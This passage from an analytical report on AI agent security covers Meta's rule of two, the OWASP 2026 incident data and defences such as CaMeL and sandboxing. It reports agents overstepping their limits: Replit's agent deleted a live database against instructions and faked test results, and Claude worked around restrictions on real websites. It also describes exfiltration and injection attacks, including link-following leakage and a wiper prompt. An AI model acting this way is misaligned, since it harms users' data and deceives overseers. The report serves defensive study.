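- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

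Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as deleting a record or making a purchase. Adding state changes covers a malicious email that makes an agent wipe a database, which the trifecta leaves out because no data is stolen. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run unattended, and a person or some other reliable check has to validate what it does.

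Meta drew on the trifecta and on a rule adopted in 2019 by the developers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser. Under that rule, Chromium code may do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, use an unsafe programming language and run with high privilege.

In Meta's main example, an email assistant can satisfy the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, running in a test environment without real data, or sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first two options would defeat the support agent's purpose, so either staff would have to check its replies or it would have to use the narrower lookup tool. The argument for the tool is that a customer's own account is not sensitive when only that customer can receive it. Meta admits that some much-wanted uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background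 processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

An agent's properties may also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that searches the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The order matters because any malicious text from the internet stays in the model's input. That text could also make the agent damage the internal systems, so the agent should lose its write access too.

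Willison welcomed the rule. He wrote that the trifecta's one problem was that it covered only data theft, and that adding "changing state" solved this neatly. He then noticed a flaw in Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change state may do harm without any private data, but that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

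Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, not just private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example in an isolated test environment. Meta also relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection to the rule but makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent reads public comments and posts to a company's official social media account. It holds no secrets, but a malicious comment could make it post a false profit warning. On Ayzenberg's reading, the account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. Developers have to decide for themselves what is sensitive, much as they have to decide what is excessive under OWASP's definition.

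Combining B and C leaves a different gap. The maintenance agent satisfies the rule because it reads no untrustworthy input, but it can still delete the database by mistake. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Willison nonetheless judged the rule the best practical advice available while reliable defences are lacking.

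Meta also suggests that MCP tools could declare which of the properties they involve. An application could then allow a call, block it or ask for approval according to the developer's policy, which would take some of the burden off users.

### Willison's position in 2026

Several large companies now sell agents that combine all three capabilities by design. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work* describes a product of the same name that brings together a team's tools, files and context. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* adds that the agent operates its own web browser and, in one mode, works across the files and apps on the user's computer. Willison (2026) called the product "extraordinarily confusing" and very powerful in a guide he filed under his blog's lethal trifecta tag.

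He was more pointed in May about Gemini Spark, a personal agent from Google that connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. He hoped Google had made it bullet-proof, because otherwise he considered it a top candidate for a "challenger disaster" in agent security. The phrase refers to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which some people blame partly on an organisation that had grown used to ignoring safety rules.

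Willison still wants developers to remove one of the capabilities, preferably with ordinary, deterministic code. In June he praised ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests but does not stop malicious text from reaching the model. He also pointed out that the need for such a mode implies that the default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

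Even rules enforced by ordinary code can have loopholes. Anthropic had stopped its Claude chatbot from visiting web addresses that the model composed itself, so that an attacker could not trick it into putting private data in an address. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links one at a time. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude from following links found on fetched pages.

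Willison has become more positive about the models themselves. In June 2026 he reported on a challenge in which people tried to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. He wrote that training appeared to make such attacks much harder, but he still advised against any production system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

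In August, Anthropic published a test of auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a separate model checks actions before they run. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models in the test. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

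Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It led Claude Code to unpack an archive and run code that unexpectedly loaded a malicious file from it. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed a malicious instruction. He agreed with Rehberger that an agent that might attract attackers is only safe to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and none of the user's credentials or personal files. The agent can still read hostile text there, but it has little private data to leak and few ways to send it out.

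## What do incidents show, and how much do the remedies help?

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list for language model applications, the first to draw on records of real failures as well as a vote. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had lacked enough data before. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

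The vote still carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but a quarter was enough to move an entry if its vote and incident rankings were far apart. Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation, which covers false output that a person or program relies on, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and moved from ninth to seventh.

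Accounts of the list differ on how closely the vote and the incidents agreed about Excessive Agency. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that they agreed "most clearly" on this risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) repeats the point but also says that they fully agree only on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is in second place. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP expressed the most confidence in that second entry. Respan (2026) says that the vote and the evidence on Excessive Agency point in the same direction, which would reconcile these accounts. The vote and the incidents probably both supported a higher place for Excessive Agency but gave it different ranks.

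If full agreement on Sensitive Information Disclosure means that it came second in both the vote and the incident data, OWASP also can't have used a weighted average of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no better than eleventh on incidents, so it would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure would have scored 2 and taken first place. In that case, OWASP must have combined something finer than ranks, such as vote scores in which prompt injection had a large lead, or adjusted the order by judgement.

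### Do strong defences explain the low injection count?

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This has some support, since the newest models resist injection much better than older ones did. But adaptive attacks beat most of the published defences that researchers tested in 2025, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better detection probably isn't keeping the count low.

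The explanation works better if "defence" includes limits on what a fooled agent can reach. An injection may then succeed without causing harm that anyone reports. A low count of successful attacks could result from either good defences or poor reporting, so to test the explanation OWASP would need records of blocked attempts, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended organisations.

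Agent incidents may well be underreported. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, and a company that runs its own online service can often fix a flaw without publishing an entry. The victim of a prompt injection may never notice it, because the agent acts through a valid login. False output is easier to spot and often makes the news, for example when a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented.

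A count also weights every record equally, whether it describes a flaw that nobody exploited or the theft of a million files. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) concludes from the incident record that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker, but the published figures do not support this because they measure how often failures occur, not what they cost.

The choice of labels could matter more than reporting. When a malicious email makes an agent forward private files, the incident involves prompt injection, Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure. Suppose there are 100 injection incidents, of which 60 leak data, 30 cause some other unwanted action and 10 do neither. If each incident gets one label, labeling by cause gives 100 cases of prompt injection, while labeling by outcome gives 10, with 60 counted as Sensitive Information Disclosure and 30 as Excessive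 Agency. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single label, prompt injection could have dropped out of the top ten for this reason alone.

Hindsight may also lead to overuse of the Excessive Agency label, because almost any permission to delete looks excessive once an agent has deleted a database. Applying the label correctly requires knowing what access the agent's task needed, and incident reports rarely include this.

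*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public dataset, shows how rules for inclusion can change a count. It includes breaches, disclosed vulnerabilities and attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. It also has one entry for each test in garak, a program that checks models for known weaknesses, so the total can rise without anyone being attacked. Each incident can have several OWASP labels, and the maintainers keep all the labels when they merge duplicate records, so widely reported incidents tend to have more.

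The rise of Excessive Agency is reasonable evidence that agents are causing harm, but weak evidence of how often they do. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects organisations replacing simple chat interfaces with agents. In that case, incidents could increase even if each agent became safer.

### Four incidents

In July 2025 an attacker planted a destructive prompt in Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code. Someone who claimed responsibility said they had proposed a change to the public code on 13 July and then received administrator credentials (SC Media, *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt*, 2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, confirmed that the attacker had used an access token to add malicious code, which went out automatically in version 1.84.0 (AWS, 2025).

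AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes a prompt that told the Amazon Q assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, including storage, servers and user accounts. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. Developers had installed the Amazon Q extension more than 964,000 times, but that total is not the number who received the bad version.

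The attacker got in through Amazon's release process, not the assistant's tools. If the code had run, Excessive Agency would have determined how much damage it did. An assistant that acts with a developer's full cloud login can delete whatever the developer can, but writing code seldom requires permission to delete user accounts.

The same month, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no changes, and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. OWASP adds that the agent produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP blames weak separation between the test and live systems, tools running outside a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic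 separation of development and live databases. With that in place, the agent could have made the same mistake without touching the live records.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OWASP's idea of excessive permissions doesn't fit this case well, because it concerns unnecessary access that someone has granted, and nobody granted the agent this access. Excessive autonomy fits if no one approved the agent's actions, and excessive functionality fits if the agent's task didn't require it to reach outside systems.

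A month later Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and the delay also suggests that nobody reviewed the tip before it was sent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents models from acting on real websites during those evaluations, but Anthropic can no longer use them to test how a model behaves on the real web.

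| Incident | Attacker involved? | Which excess? | Lethal trifecta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Yes | Permissions, probably functionality | Probably, but the attacker sought deletion |
| Replit, July 2025 | No | Permissions and autonomy | Not established |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | None reported | Probably autonomy, perhaps functionality | Not established |
| Police tip, July 2026 | None reported | Autonomy | Not established; no private data reported |

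Three of the four incidents have no known attacker, and none is reported to have involved injected text that led to the theft of private data. The trifecta therefore does little to explain these cases, although it was never meant to cover deletion or false reports. The cases are also far from a random sample, because a deleted database is easy to notice, while people whose data is stolen through a hidden instruction may never find out.

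### One case, several categories

Two OWASP documents from December 2025 classify the Amazon Q and Replit cases differently. In the launch post for the agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and Replit as an example of rogue agents, a category for misaligned, deceptive or self-directed behaviour. OWASP's threat taxonomy puts both under supply chain attacks, although the launch post describes the taxonomy as "synchronised" with the list.

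The Amazon Q incident can reasonably be classified as either a supply chain attack or tool misuse, because the malicious prompt reached developers through the supply chain and was meant to make the agent misuse its tools.

The Replit incident is a poor fit for supply chain attacks, which the taxonomy defines as adversaries compromising upstream components such as plugins or updates, because nobody has reported an adversary in the case. The false test results give some support to the "rogue agents" label, but the causes OWASP names come closest to Excessive Agency. Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin's data, but a company that followed the supply chain label might start checking signatures on its software components, which would not have helped.

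The launch post also uses the GitHub MCP exploit as an example of poisoned supply-chain components, even though the attack came through an ordinary GitHub issue and the server was unmodified. Anyone counting incidents by OWASP category therefore needs to know whether the label describes how the attacker got in, what the agent did or which control was missing.

### Separating the plan from the data

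*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, the most ambitious remedy with published measurements. CaMeL aims to stop untrusted text from deciding which actions an agent takes. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

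1. A first model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the two values. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, it may refuse to send a confidential document to an address that isn't allowed to receive it.

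A malicious line in the notes cannot add a step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes. The line could still supply a false address for Bob, so the labels and policy are necessary. They are a stricter form of the taint tracing that OWASP recommended in 2023.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workplace, banking, travel and messaging applications. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security (67% in the paper's first version), compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge for models.

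"Provable" here means that injected text cannot cause an action that the policies forbid. Someone still has to write good policies, and the second model can still return a false summary. The design also works poorly when the plan depends on something the agent has to read first. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete everything on a to-do list, the first model can't plan the steps without seeing the list.

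### Taking tools away

A simpler approach is to remove tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues (2024) tested this in the paper that introduced the *AgentDojo* benchmark. Their filter had the model choose the tools it needed based only on the user's request, then disabled the rest. This cut the attack success rate from about half to 7.5% without reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed.

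The filter fails when the model can't tell in advance which tools a task will require. It also can't help when the attacker needs only the tools that the task requires, which was true in 17% of the test cases. Those cases roughly measure how much tool misuse remains after a developer removes every unnecessary tool, at least in this benchmark.

Rules about the values in a tool call can deal with some of that remainder. *Progent* (Shi, He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets developers specify which tools an agent may use and with what values, for example by listing permitted payees. A program outside the model enforces the rules. This cut attack success on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. The developer has to anticipate the legitimate values, which is easy for a limit on seats but hard for an assistant that writes to new people every day.

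Softer measures achieve less. Privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices in the 2026 experiment, but they leave every tool available, so the model can still choose an over-privileged one.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, opposes limiting AI systems' agency. He told ReversingLabs that doing so also limits their ability to find and repair their own security flaws, and that "The cure for excessive agency is more agency". The AgentDojo results suggest that limits can reduce performance on ordinary office tasks only modestly, but the benchmark doesn't test self-repair. His argument is weaker for irreversible actions, since an agent that can fix its own code may not be able to recover a customer's stolen data.

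### Asking a person

Human approval depends on reviewers paying attention. OWASP lists overwhelmed reviewers as a threat (T10), in which attackers exploit fatigue by sending a flood of requests or creating false time pressure. Reviewers can also tire without an attacker. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

That figure doesn't prove that people were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves 93% at random will let through about 93% of the dangerous ones, while a careful user with the same overall approval rate could stop them all. The useful measure is the share of dangerous requests that people approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

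Anthropic nonetheless took the figure as a sign of fatigue and gave it as a reason for building auto mode, which makes many of these decisions for users. Users could already avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which Anthropic considered safe but laborious to maintain, or by turning off all permission checks, which it considered unsafe in most situations.

Auto mode's checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because there were only 52 such cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The checker is therefore better than no checks, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether it is better than an attentive person.

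People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. This works for a coding error that someone can undo, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

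A sandbox can reduce how often people have to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because the agent could work freely within set limits on files and network access. Reviewers then have more time for the requests that cross those limits.
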